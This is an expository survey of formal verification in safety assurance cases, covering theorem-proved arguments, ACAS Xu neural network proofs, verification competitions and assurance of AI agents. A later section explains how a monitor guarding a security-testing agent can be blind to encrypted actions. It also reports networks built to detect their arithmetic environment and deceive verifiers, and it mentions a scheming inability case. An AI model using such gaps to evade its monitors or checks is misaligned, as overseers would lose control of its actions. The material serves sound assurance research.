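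Each proof starts from three kinds of premise. The domain theory contains general facts about arithmetic, the programming language and the application. The assumptions are conditions that a safety engineer has written down, such as the physical units of the input signals. The preconditions describe the state of the program just before the point in question. The prover has to show that the safety condition follows from these premises together.

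The translation uses a template for each rule of logic. The conclusion of a proof step becomes a goal, the rule becomes a strategy, and the premises become goals beneath it. For example, if the prover proves "A and B" by conjunction introduction, the diagram has a goal "A and B", a strategy naming the rule, and two lower goals, "A" and "B". If a step temporarily assumes something, a justification box records the assumption.

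Basir and colleagues tried this on part of the software that controls a vehicle's orientation, using the prover Muscadet. One of their diagrams shows that a proof relies on the assumption that a certain number in the program represents an angular velocity. The prover treats all premises alike, so a reader of the raw proof could easily miss that an engineer supplied this one and that it might be wrong.

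The diagrams contained far too much detail. The authors removed bookkeeping steps and merged groups of similar steps, but still called the straightforward conversion "far from satisfactory". They also report that mistakes are very rare in theorem provers but much more common in the domain theory, where standard proof checking does not detect them. If the domain theory contradicts itself, the prover may produce a proof that is logically correct but worthless.

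A second paper, *Deriving Safety Cases for Hierarchical Structure in Model-Based Development* (Basir, Denney and Fischer, 2010), surrounded the formulas with more ordinary language. Graydon points out that one of its goals, "Formal proof that Quat4::quat(NED, Body) holds for Fc.cpp", names a document instead of making a claim. In 2009 the researchers expected to eventually produce a comprehensive safety case for the program. By 2012 Denney and two other colleagues were generating only the parts about software components and joining them to arguments written by hand.

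Engineers can also cite a proof as evidence without generating an argument from it, so Graydon doubts how much work the method saves. Rushby, who favours formal checking, also objects to generating arguments from proofs. He compares a program proof to a computer simulation of airflow over a wing, since nobody copies the simulation's internal steps into the safety case. He thinks the case should explain why the proved formula means what the claim says, why the mathematical model matches the real program, and why the proof software is trustworthy.

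### The hazard argument in a theorem prover

In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) took a short argument about a control system with three hazards and typed it into PVS, a verification system developed at his institute, SRI. The argument's main rule is that a system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard. PVS checked the argument in seconds and listed the premises used.

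The completeness of the hazard list comes from this premise, slightly simplified:

`good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES allhazards = {H1, H2, H3}`

It means that if the hazard analysis document is good, then H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. Once the reviewers are satisfied with the document, they add `good_doc(hazard_doc)` to the premises, and PVS derives by modus ponens that the list is complete.

This is the same gap as in the infusion pump argument. PVS does not detect it, because the author has written the doubtful inference as a premise. Rushby intends `good_doc` to mean that the reviewers agree the document establishes that there are only three hazards. With that meaning the premise is acceptable, but a reviewer who relies only on the name might approve the document merely because it is thorough and well written.

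Rushby uses the same approval to establish that H2 is potentially catastrophic. A reviewer who accepts that rating but doubts that the list is complete can record both judgments only if the author splits `good_doc` into two predicates.

### What a mechanical check can find

Software can find syntax and type errors. Some authors build their cases from patterns, which are reusable arguments with blanks to fill in. Matsuno and Taguchi, whose work Graydon surveys, give the example of a user writing "Railway hazards" in a blank meant for the name of a system. If each blank has a specified type, a program can reject this entry. Graydon knows of no evidence that authors often make such mistakes, or that an ordinary read-through would miss them.

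A theorem prover can also find invalid steps. Rushby cites an argument that many university students wrongly call valid: "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly." The flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. A prover would fail to derive the conclusion, and some provers can produce a counterexample.

Premises need a separate check for contradictions, because anything follows from contradictory premises. Suppose one part of an assurance case for a pump states that nobody can switch the alarm off, and another part states that maintenance staff can. The first statement implies that either nobody can switch the alarm off or all hazards are managed. By the second statement, somebody can switch it off, so all hazards are managed. Every step is valid, so a proof checker would accept the proof. Software can check for contradictions by looking for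 a possible situation in which all the premises are true. Rushby adds that simple programs can check that an argument is connected, complete and free of circular reasoning. Later tools such as s(CASP), which runs an argument as a logic program, can do some of these checks.

### What it misses

A prover cannot detect equivocation. Graydon gives an example, written in the programming language Prolog, about a fictional company called Desert Bank. The premises are that Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that each particular bank is next to whatever banks in general are next to. Prolog derives the conclusion that Desert Bank is next to a river. A human reader notices at once that "bank" means a business in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second, but the program uses one symbol for both.

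Graydon also considered what formalisation would do to each kind of fallacy in the three industrial safety cases.

| Fallacy | Instances | What can still go wrong in formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The author writes the bad inference as a rule, such as "if reviewers have read the code and the unit tests passed, the program meets its deadlines" |
| Misleading language | 10 | The symbol is exact, but the sentence that defines it is ambiguous |
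| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The prover does not know what evidence the claim needs |
| Red herring | 5 | The prover ignores an irrelevant premise unless the author adds a rule that uses it |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | The author asserts that what is true of some members of a set is true of all |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The prover blocks invalid steps, but the author can still base a premise on evidence that does not support it |
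| Fallacious composition | 2 | The prover does not know how the real components affect each other |

Writing the arguments in logic might still have helped. Rushby accepts that the fallacies in the three cases do not exactly correspond to errors of logic, but thinks that a deductive framework makes such fallacies less likely and easier to detect. In the aircraft separation case, the author would have had to write down the missing premise about training specifications, and might have noticed that it was false. That benefit would come from writing the premise out in full, which an author can also do in plain English without a theorem prover.

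Ambiguous language may also have an easier remedy than formal logic. Attwood, Conmy and Kelly (2014) propose a dictionary that defines a field's terms, together with fixed sentence patterns for claims. These would give an argument some of the precision of symbols while keeping it in words.

### The dispute over costs and benefits

The main drawback Graydon names is that fewer people can read a formal argument. Software engineers learn formal logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. These people need the safety case long after the system goes into service, for example when an operator wants to change a procedure and must know which safety claims depend on it. If formalisation causes them to make more dangerous mistakes than the prover catches, it makes the system less safe.

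Some practitioners have resisted using formal logic. Haley and colleagues, whose work Graydon surveys, divide a security argument into a formal proof and an informal argument for the proof's premises. Some of their industrial partners saw no use in the proof and wanted to go straight to the informal argument. The researchers replied that the proof shows which premises need support, but Graydon notes that they did not explain why the argument has to be formal to show this.

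Formalising also takes time, especially when authors write the argument in words first and then translate it. It may make evidence harder to judge, too. How good a test has to be depends on what the case uses it for, and a reader of a GSN diagram can see this by following the arrows upwards.

Rushby responds to the concern about losing readers by saying that he does not want to replace GSN, only to check arguments that people have developed in GSN or any other way. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* treats communication and reasoning as equally important purposes of an assurance case. Rushby also suggests that reviewers could remove a premise from a formal argument and see which conclusions fail. This would show whether the argument needs the premise but, as Graydon objects, not how strong the evidence for it has to be. Keeping a formal version alongside the original also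 adds work, because someone has to check after every change that the two still mean the same thing.

Rushby's argument for formal logic rests partly on his own experience with theorem provers, which have repeatedly found flaws in arguments of his that he had thought "either cast iron, or obvious". Those arguments were about software and designs, though, and he describes the arguments in safety cases as large but simple. He also doubts that human reviewers would reliably notice if someone made a small change to a sound safety case that made it unsound.

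Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, adds that a large case is too big for anyone to grasp as a whole, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time. They can do this with deductive steps. If a step is inductive, either its gap is negligible, in which case the author could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the case has to make up for it, and then the reviewer cannot judge the step alone. This is a reason to prefer deduction, whether or not a machine does the checking. (Graydon's answer, that deduction only moves the uncertainty into the premises, comes up again with Assurance 2.0.)

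Rushby and Graydon disagree most sharply about what people still have to read once a machine has checked the logic. Rushby expects them to concentrate on each piece of evidence and each assumption in isolation. Graydon thinks they must also see how the argument uses them. His example is a program's running time, measured on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts the program. The measurement may be accurate and still not support a claim about deadlines. An author could meet this objection by adding "without interruptions" to the premise, but only after thinking of interruptions. If nobody has thought of them, a reviewer who sees both the measurement and the deadline claim is more likely to notice the problem than one who sees only the measurement.

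Cassano and Maibaum consider classical logic inadequate for safety arguments and want to build an inference system on Toulmin's model instead. In *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, they compare "All identified system hazards have been mitigated; therefore the system is safe" with "Pigs can fly; therefore the system is safe". Classical logic classes both as invalid, although the first is plainly a better argument. Rushby's test of looking for a believable missing premise also distinguishes the two, but it relies on a judgement about the world that a prover cannot make.

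Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* distinguishes doubts about the reasoning in a safety case, which software can in principle check, from doubts about how much people know about the system and its surroundings. He considers the second kind the main challenge. If he is right, even a perfect proof checker would remove only the smaller part of the doubt about a safety case.

### The experiments Graydon proposed

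Graydon sketched ways to measure five of the possible effects:

- **Finding formal fallacies.** One group of volunteers reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another group looks for both kinds. The difference in time shows how much work a machine could save, and the formal fallacies that the second group misses show how much a machine could add.
- **Effort.** Volunteers translate an informal argument into logic while the researchers time them, allowing for practice and previous experience with formal methods.
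- **Readability.** People from the professions that use safety cases read either a formal or an informal version of the same argument. The researchers compare their speed and comprehension and ask about their training.
- **Filling in patterns.** Some volunteers fill in and review ordinary patterns, while others use a tool that checks the entries. The researchers count the errors in each group.
- **Judging evidence.** Assessors decide whether the evidence in a case is sufficient, with and without formalisation. Nobody knows the right answers, but if the assessors disagree widely, at least some of them must be wrong.

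The readability experiment would test Graydon's main worry directly. The experiment on formal fallacies would be less informative about Rushby's position, because its volunteers review a finished argument. To test whether deductive writing prevents fallacies, researchers would have to ask some authors to write a case deductively and others to write it the usual way, then have reviewers compare the errors.

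Rushby asked for experiments before Graydon did. In 2010 he called them the most important task for the future. In November 2015 he was still asking for them, but now to find out whether authors can build a complete argument from deductive steps. He suspected this would be easier for claims that software is correct than for claims that a whole system is safe.

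## Universal claims about a neural network: the aircraft collision-avoidance proofs

Researchers have proved universal claims, each covering infinitely many inputs, about a set of small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, but the proofs do not show that an aircraft carrying the networks is safe. This contrast supports Rushby's suspicion about software and whole systems.

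### The networks and one verified property

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

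Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left, and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects the network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

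The network has 300 nodes, arranged in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. Engineers call such a node a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. Their third property, which they proved, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers a region R of inputs that meet all these conditions:

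- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so the two aircraft point almost exactly at each other.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The property is that for every network N in a set of 42, and for every input x in R, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. In symbols, with a standing for any advisory and COC for "clear of conflict":

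∀N ∀x (x ∈ R → ∃a (score of a < score of COC))

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so some other advisory must always score lower.

### How a solver proves it

A solver proves the property by searching R for an exception, an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the universal claim is true.

Every ReLU node is in one of two states, passing its sum on or giving zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the problem consists of linear equations and inequalities, and a standard algorithm called simplex can decide whether they have a solution. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues extended simplex so that nodes may temporarily hold inconsistent values, which the solver then repairs. The solver splits the problem into two cases only when a node has needed repair five times. It also keeps calculating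 upper and lower limits for each node. After it had split on about a tenth of the nodes, these limits often determined the state of all the rest. The 42 proofs of the third property took just under eight hours in total.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a network with one input x and two ReLUs, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Suppose the claim is that the output is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need an output above 1. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is x, so x would have to exceed 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives zero and the output is −x, so x would have to be below −1. Both cases contradict the limits on x, so checking them proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

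The paper also states that this network's output is "always identical to its input". That is true for inputs from 0 to 1, the range in the worked example, but an input of −0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The error does not affect the algorithm, but it shows how easily a universal claim can extend beyond the inputs for which it is true.

### Where verification stands in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools. Three of them settled all 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu property with a network, proving the property in 139 cases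 and refuting it in 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver ran for more than four and a half days on the first property alone and timed out on four of the 45 networks.

Some tools now handle much larger networks. The competition's overall winner proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Most of these properties concern small changes to a picture. The only language problems in the competition use classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which sort sentences after a larger model has turned them into lists of numbers.

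A tool can answer "proved" without submitting a proof that another program could check. When two tools disagree, the organisers ask for a counterexample from the tool that reported the property false, and if there is none, they accept the other tool's answer. An answer of "proved" therefore counts as correct unless somebody refutes it. Eight tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool named ACT reported 200 proofs, while the overall winner reported 123. The designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the results cannot show whether ACT's additional proofs are right.

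The ACAS Xu results are better supported. Three tools reached the same totals without a penalty, although two of them use related techniques. Anyone can also check the 47 counterexamples by running them through the networks. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every tool.

### Auditing the claim

Suppose the author of an assurance case wants to use the third property to argue that an aircraft with ACAS Xu behaves safely:

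- The networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.
- Therefore, the aircraft behaves safely when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

A reviewer can examine this argument, or any other that relies on a universal claim, by asking five questions:

1. What does "every" range over?
2. Does the real case belong to that domain?
3. Does the claim rest on a proof, on a list that someone takes to be complete, or on a sample?
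4. Can anyone find a counterexample?
5. Does the domain have any members?

The author's premise is already broader than the theorem. "The networks" suggests all 45, but Katz and colleagues left out the three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away, presumably because no turn is necessary so early. "Never" also omits the limits on distance, direction and speed, so this is a case of suppressed quantification.

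The speed limits exclude most real encounters. A speed of 980 feet per second is about 1,075 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners usually cruise. The theorem does not apply to a drone flying at a third of that speed, even if the intruder is straight ahead. The network may well give good advice in that case, but that claim would need its own proof. The inputs are also sensor readings, which can be wrong. If the intruder is 1,700 feet away and the sensor reports 1,900, the real situation fits the description of R but the input lies outside R.

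On the third question, the claim rests on a proof for the inputs and a list for the networks. The list is complete because combining five previous advisories with nine time values gives exactly 45 networks. But if the author cites all the proved properties as evidence that the system handles every dangerous encounter, the properties serve as a list of dangerous situations, and nobody has argued that this list is complete. Some verification methods rely on a similar premise. Katz and colleagues describe one that checks a finite grid of points around an input, and its result holds for the whole neighbourhood only if the grid represents the points in between.

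In 2017, a search for counterexamples found violations of the eighth and second properties. The eighth property is that after a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, the network either repeats that advisory or reports "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither, and the developers planned to retrain it. The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. That may be a good reason to keep the networks, but an assurance case could no longer include the second property as a claim.

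A universal claim about an empty domain is true whatever the system does. This is a practical danger in network verification because the competition's file format describes the counterexample, and a tool reports success when nothing fits the description. If an author mistypes the region as "at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500 feet", the tool therefore reports a proof. A reviewer can rule this out by deleting the condition on the outputs and checking that the solver can find an input in the region. R passes this test because it contains the input for an intruder dead ahead at 1,600 feet, with a relative heading of 3.12 radians and both aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second.

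Even with an accurate premise, the argument is invalid. A network could satisfy the third property by always advising a turn towards the side the intruder is also turning to. If the aircraft are at the same height, advice that begins in R also comes too late to make much difference, so safety depends on what the networks advised earlier. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in about 0.93 seconds. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time.

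To make the step deductive, the author would have to add several premises:

- The program on board computes the same outputs as the network that the solver analysed.
- The sensor readings are accurate enough to place each encounter in the right region.
- The system consults the right network and issues the advisory with the lowest score.
- The aircraft carries out the advisory in time.
- The advisories over the whole encounter keep the two aircraft apart.

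The network proofs support none of these, and Katz and colleagues do not claim that they do. They leave the question of whether following the advice avoids collisions to later work. A later section examines Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, which has a universal premise about human oversight that needs the same audit.

### What a clean test record supports

Testing can support a different kind of claim, a bound on how often a system fails. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the probability that it passes 300 independent trials drawn from those cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, this is about 0.049, so a system that fails more than 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that 300 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence.

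For larger numbers of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ladkin discussed a target for aircraft separation of one collision in 200 million flight hours. By this rule, supporting that target at 95% confidence would take about 600 million flight hours without a collision.

The bound requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the cases the system will meet in use. The calculation does not apply if a tester runs 300 slight variations of one encounter, or samples easy encounters for a system that will face hard ones. The bound also requires someone to recognise each failure.

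Such trials cannot prove a universal claim, however many are run. A network that fails on one input in a million would pass 300 random trials 99.97% of the time, and an adversary who knows a failing input can use it every time. Katz and colleagues therefore consider even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work insufficient to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour.

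SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, samples many inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs for violations. It reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported 115 proofs on ACAS Xu without a penalty, but received two penalties on a set of image generation problems, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. An assurance case should treat both sets of answers as the results of a thorough search rather than as proofs.

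### Counterexamples from floating-point arithmetic

The premise that the on-board program computes the same outputs as the analysed network is almost never exactly true. Solvers usually reason about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and so need rounding after each operation. Katz and colleagues' solver also used floating-point arithmetic. They measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct results.

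Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for counterexamples to verified claims. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. They used a verifier meant to determine definitively whether any slightly altered version of an image would change the classification. They darkened an image step by step until the verifier only just confirmed that no such version existed. They then took the altered version that came closest to changing the classification and added tiny random changes until rounding errors caused it to be classified differently.

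Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each collection with five ways of running the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 attempts. Each success is a counterexample to a claim that the verifier had reported as proved. The colour photographs produced 66 of them, and there were some for each of the five ways of running the network. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger range of alterations than the assurance case needs offers no guarantee, because the error can be much larger in some networks.

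Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a perfect verifier would not solve the problem. They distinguish bounds on the exact output of the mathematical network from bounds on the output of a deployed program. The two differ because the result of floating-point arithmetic depends on the order of operations. In one common format, with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that spreads a sum over many processors may change the order from one run to the next.

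Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a network classifies images correctly in exact arithmetic and passes verification, but gives wrong answers for most inputs in a particular computing environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

These results show that this argument is invalid: "The network satisfies the property for every input; this program runs the network; so this program satisfies the property for every input." In the first premise, "the network" is a mathematical function, but in the second it is a set of stored numbers that a computer processes in some order. The results do not show that the ACAS Xu networks have such faults, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept, and Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive.

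An author can repair the argument with a margin. Suppose a solver proves that for every input in R, some advisory scores at least m lower than "clear of conflict", and that every score the on-board program computes is within e of the exact score. Rounding can then shift each score by at most e, which narrows the gap between the two by at most 2e. If 2e is less than m, "clear of conflict" still does not have the lowest score. The repaired argument is valid, but the author now has to establish e for the actual program and hardware. Jia and Rinard expect tight bounds of this kind to be extremely hard to obtain. As an alternative, they suggest networks that use only coarse, fixed steps between values, because rounding to the nearest step can remove the errors altogether.

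The competition has the same difficulty with its counterexamples. Until 2025 the organisers allowed a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be correct under the rules. In 2026 they removed the tolerance for inputs but kept one of 10⁻⁴ for outputs. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof, so opposite answers can still both score in borderline cases.

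### Checked theorems and deployed AI agents

The gap between a theorem and a deployed system is wider for AI agents, which use tools and act on other computers. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, present a theory of agents that test websites for security flaws. An operator writes a contract listing the agent's permitted targets and actions, and a monitor blocks every action that would break it. Their central theorem is that every sequence of actions the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, whatever the language model proposes. They checked the core of the theory in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

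David and colleagues distinguish confidence in the proof from confidence that the theorem applies to a real system. Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions as they wrote them. Applying it to a real system requires further assumptions that Lean does not check. Every action of the relevant kinds must appear in the model as a correctly described event, and every such event must reach the monitor before the action happens. If the monitor refuses an action, there must be no way to carry it out.

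Whether these assumptions hold depends on where engineers install the monitor. A contract might allow the agent to read web pages but not to submit data to them. If the connection is encrypted, a monitor in the core of the operating system can detect which computer the agent contacts but not whether the agent is reading or submitting data. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the system, because the events the monitor receives lack the information needed to check the contract.

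In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) defines the domain of a universal claim about an agent as the completed runs of one deployment. A deployment combines a language model and its settings, a prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment, which includes the users. Changing any component may change the runs, so rewriting the prompt, for example, creates a new domain. Reusing the old evidence then requires a premise that the change does not affect the property in question.

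Huang's example is a set of 456 recorded runs of an agent that handles telephone customers' problems. Counting rule violations in these runs establishes facts about them only. Several checking methods together flagged 407 runs, and Huang adds that the other 49 are not evidence of compliance.

One rule forbids the agent to restore a line after a record has shown that its contract has ended. A gate that refuses such actions enforces this rule in every run of the deployment that includes the gate, provided that every relevant action passes through it and that the information it checks is still in force when the action happens. Huang distinguishes between a record showing that the contract has ended and the contract actually having ended. The gate enforces only the rule about the record, which is equivalent to a rule about the contract itself only if the records are available and up to date.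 ACAS Xu has the same gap between a sensor reading and the real distance.

### When an assumption fails

All these guarantees have the form "if the assumptions hold, the system behaves correctly". Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, write this as a safety contract:

∀i (A(i) → G(i, M(i)))

The contract requires the model's output M(i) to meet the guarantee G for every input i that meets the assumptions A. An input that violates the assumptions satisfies the contract whatever the model outputs, so a system can fulfil the contract and still be dangerous when the assumptions fail. Herd and colleagues therefore add a separate claim that the system is resilient, meaning it remains safe when the assumptions do not hold.

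They use subjective logic, a method for calculating with uncertain beliefs, to combine the claims. An opinion about a claim consists of three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would give the claim without any evidence. The expected probability of the claim is the belief plus the product of the uncertainty and the base rate.

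The example is a car that must recognise construction signs so that it can return control to the driver. The assumptions are that the camera works properly and that conditions stay within its specification.

| Claim | Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the assumptions hold, the car recognises each construction sign | 500 of 510 signs recognised | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.979 |
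| The assumptions hold | Judgement: "very likely", with high confidence | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 |
| If they fail, the car detects this and switches the function off | None yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The function meets its safety requirements | The three claims above | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 |

The first row needs rewording. "The car recognises each construction sign" is false as a universal claim, because the test produced ten counterexamples. The 0.979 is an estimate of how often the car recognises a single sign. Herd and colleagues accept that real systems will always make some errors and that assurance has to show the error rate is tolerable, but the goals in their diagram still use "each". The difference matters to a driver because a car that recognises each sign with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, has only about a 36% chance of recognising fifty in a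 row.

The result in the last row also looks too high. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of meeting the requirements is the chance that the assumptions hold times the chance of success if they hold, plus the chance that they fail times the chance of success if they fail. With the expected values in the table, this is 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. The belief and uncertainty in the last row also give 94% if the base rate is 0.5, the usual choice for a claim with two possible answers. They give 98% only with a base rate above 0.9, which means assuming in advance that the function is probably safe.

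Even the 94% includes more than four percentage points that depend on a shutdown mechanism nobody has shown to exist. If the car has no such mechanism and every violation of the assumptions counts as a failure, the figure drops to about 89%.

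## Assurance 2.0: deductive steps resting on judged evidence

Herd and colleagues calculated a single probability for their whole argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want reviewers to decide first whether the argument and its evidence establish the top-level claim. They call their method Assurance 2.0. To warn against starting with probabilities, they cite Graydon and Holloway, who altered the examples in twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from every proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the calculations fail because people use them both to check that an argument holds together and to measure how confident a reader should be.

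### How the method works

An Assurance 2.0 argument is built from the five CAE blocks. In its interior steps, the subclaims and side-claim together must guarantee the claim above them. Its lowest steps lead from evidence to a claim. Evidence cannot guarantee a claim, since a test report, for example, never logically entails a claim about a pump. People therefore judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim. If they find the support strong enough, they treat the claim as a true premise in the rest of the argument. Authors and reviewers also look for defeaters, answer those they can, and assess the risk of any that remain.

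Philosophers call this way of reading an argument natural language deductivism. The reader treats an argument in ordinary words as an attempted proof whose premises are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, to stress that everyday arguments do not work like this. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are concerned with assurance cases, not everyday arguments, and they use the name proudly.

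Assurance 2.0 also keeps complicated reasoning out of the argument. Engineers who prove that a program meets its specification use a separate tool, and the case cites the result as evidence. The remaining argument is simple enough that the method's software, Clarissa/asce, can check its validity from the shape of the diagram. The parts must be connected, there must be one top-level claim, and every branch must end in evidence or a stated assumption. The software does not interpret the words in the boxes, so people have to judge whether each step is convincing.

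Bloomfield and Rushby include that human judgement in their definition of "sound". A case is sound in their sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is valid.
- Reviewers agree that the written justification for each interior step gives them indefeasible confidence that the claims below entail the claim above.
- The evidence gives them indefeasible confidence in the claims it supports, and measures of its weight are strongly positive.

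Classical soundness requires true premises. Here, well-justified premises are enough, so a sound case can have a false top-level claim.

### Indefeasible justification

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the idea of indefeasibility from epistemology. A belief is indefeasibly justified if no new information would make its holder give it up. Since nobody can know that, Rushby uses a practical version, which requires that the people responsible cannot imagine any such information. They may still have doubts, but they must have identified them and be confident that none would change the decision.

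He explains the need for this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she learned that, she would no longer accept the clock's reading as a reason for her belief. An assurance case can also reach a true conclusion by luck, for example if a team forgets to look for electrical hazards in a pump that happens to have none.

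A defeater can also be wrong. In another standard example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would undermine the witness's belief. But she has dementia, and there is no twin. The criterion therefore has to be that no *undefeated* defeater exists. Philosophers have argued ever since about where the chain of defeaters ends, and Rushby does not enter that debate.

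Critics may object that nobody can think of every unknown problem, or that reviewers could raise trivial defeaters endlessly. Rushby answers that the criterion is meant to be demanding, and that a good case already records the answers to most trivial challenges. A weakness of his practical version is that a team with little imagination or experience will find it easier to meet, because such a team will think of fewer defeaters. It is therefore important that outsiders take part in the search for defeaters.

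### Weighing the evidence

A case's author first uses evidence to establish what someone measured, then argues from the measurement to a useful conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger in the second step with the US Army Air Force's attempt to decide where to add armour to its aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the data covered only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could be hit and still return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes.

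Once the useful claim is clear, reviewers judge how much the evidence raises their confidence in it. P(C) is the probability a reviewer gives claim C before seeing evidence E, and P(C | E) is the probability afterwards. A high P(C | E) does not show that the evidence is good, because the reviewer may have been nearly certain already. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore compares the two probabilities, as a ratio or a difference.

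The Keynes measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio:

log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

The Eells measure, which dates from 1982, is the later probability minus the earlier one:

P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose a reviewer gives the claim "the pump's alarm sounds whenever the tube is blocked" a probability of 0.6 before reading the test report and 0.9 afterwards. The Keynes measure, using base-10 logarithms, is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.18. The Eells measure is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. On both measures, a positive number means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative number means it counts against the claim.

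These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible scores. If a reviewer starts at 0.6, even evidence that made them certain would score only 0.22 on the Keynes measure and 0.4 on the Eells measure. From a neutral 0.5, the highest possible Keynes measure is 0.30. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 0.26 for an expert who goes from neutral to confident (0.9), which is close to that maximum, but they call it "rather lukewarm". A fixed threshold on the Keynes measure would thus reject good evidence for any claim that already seemed likely.

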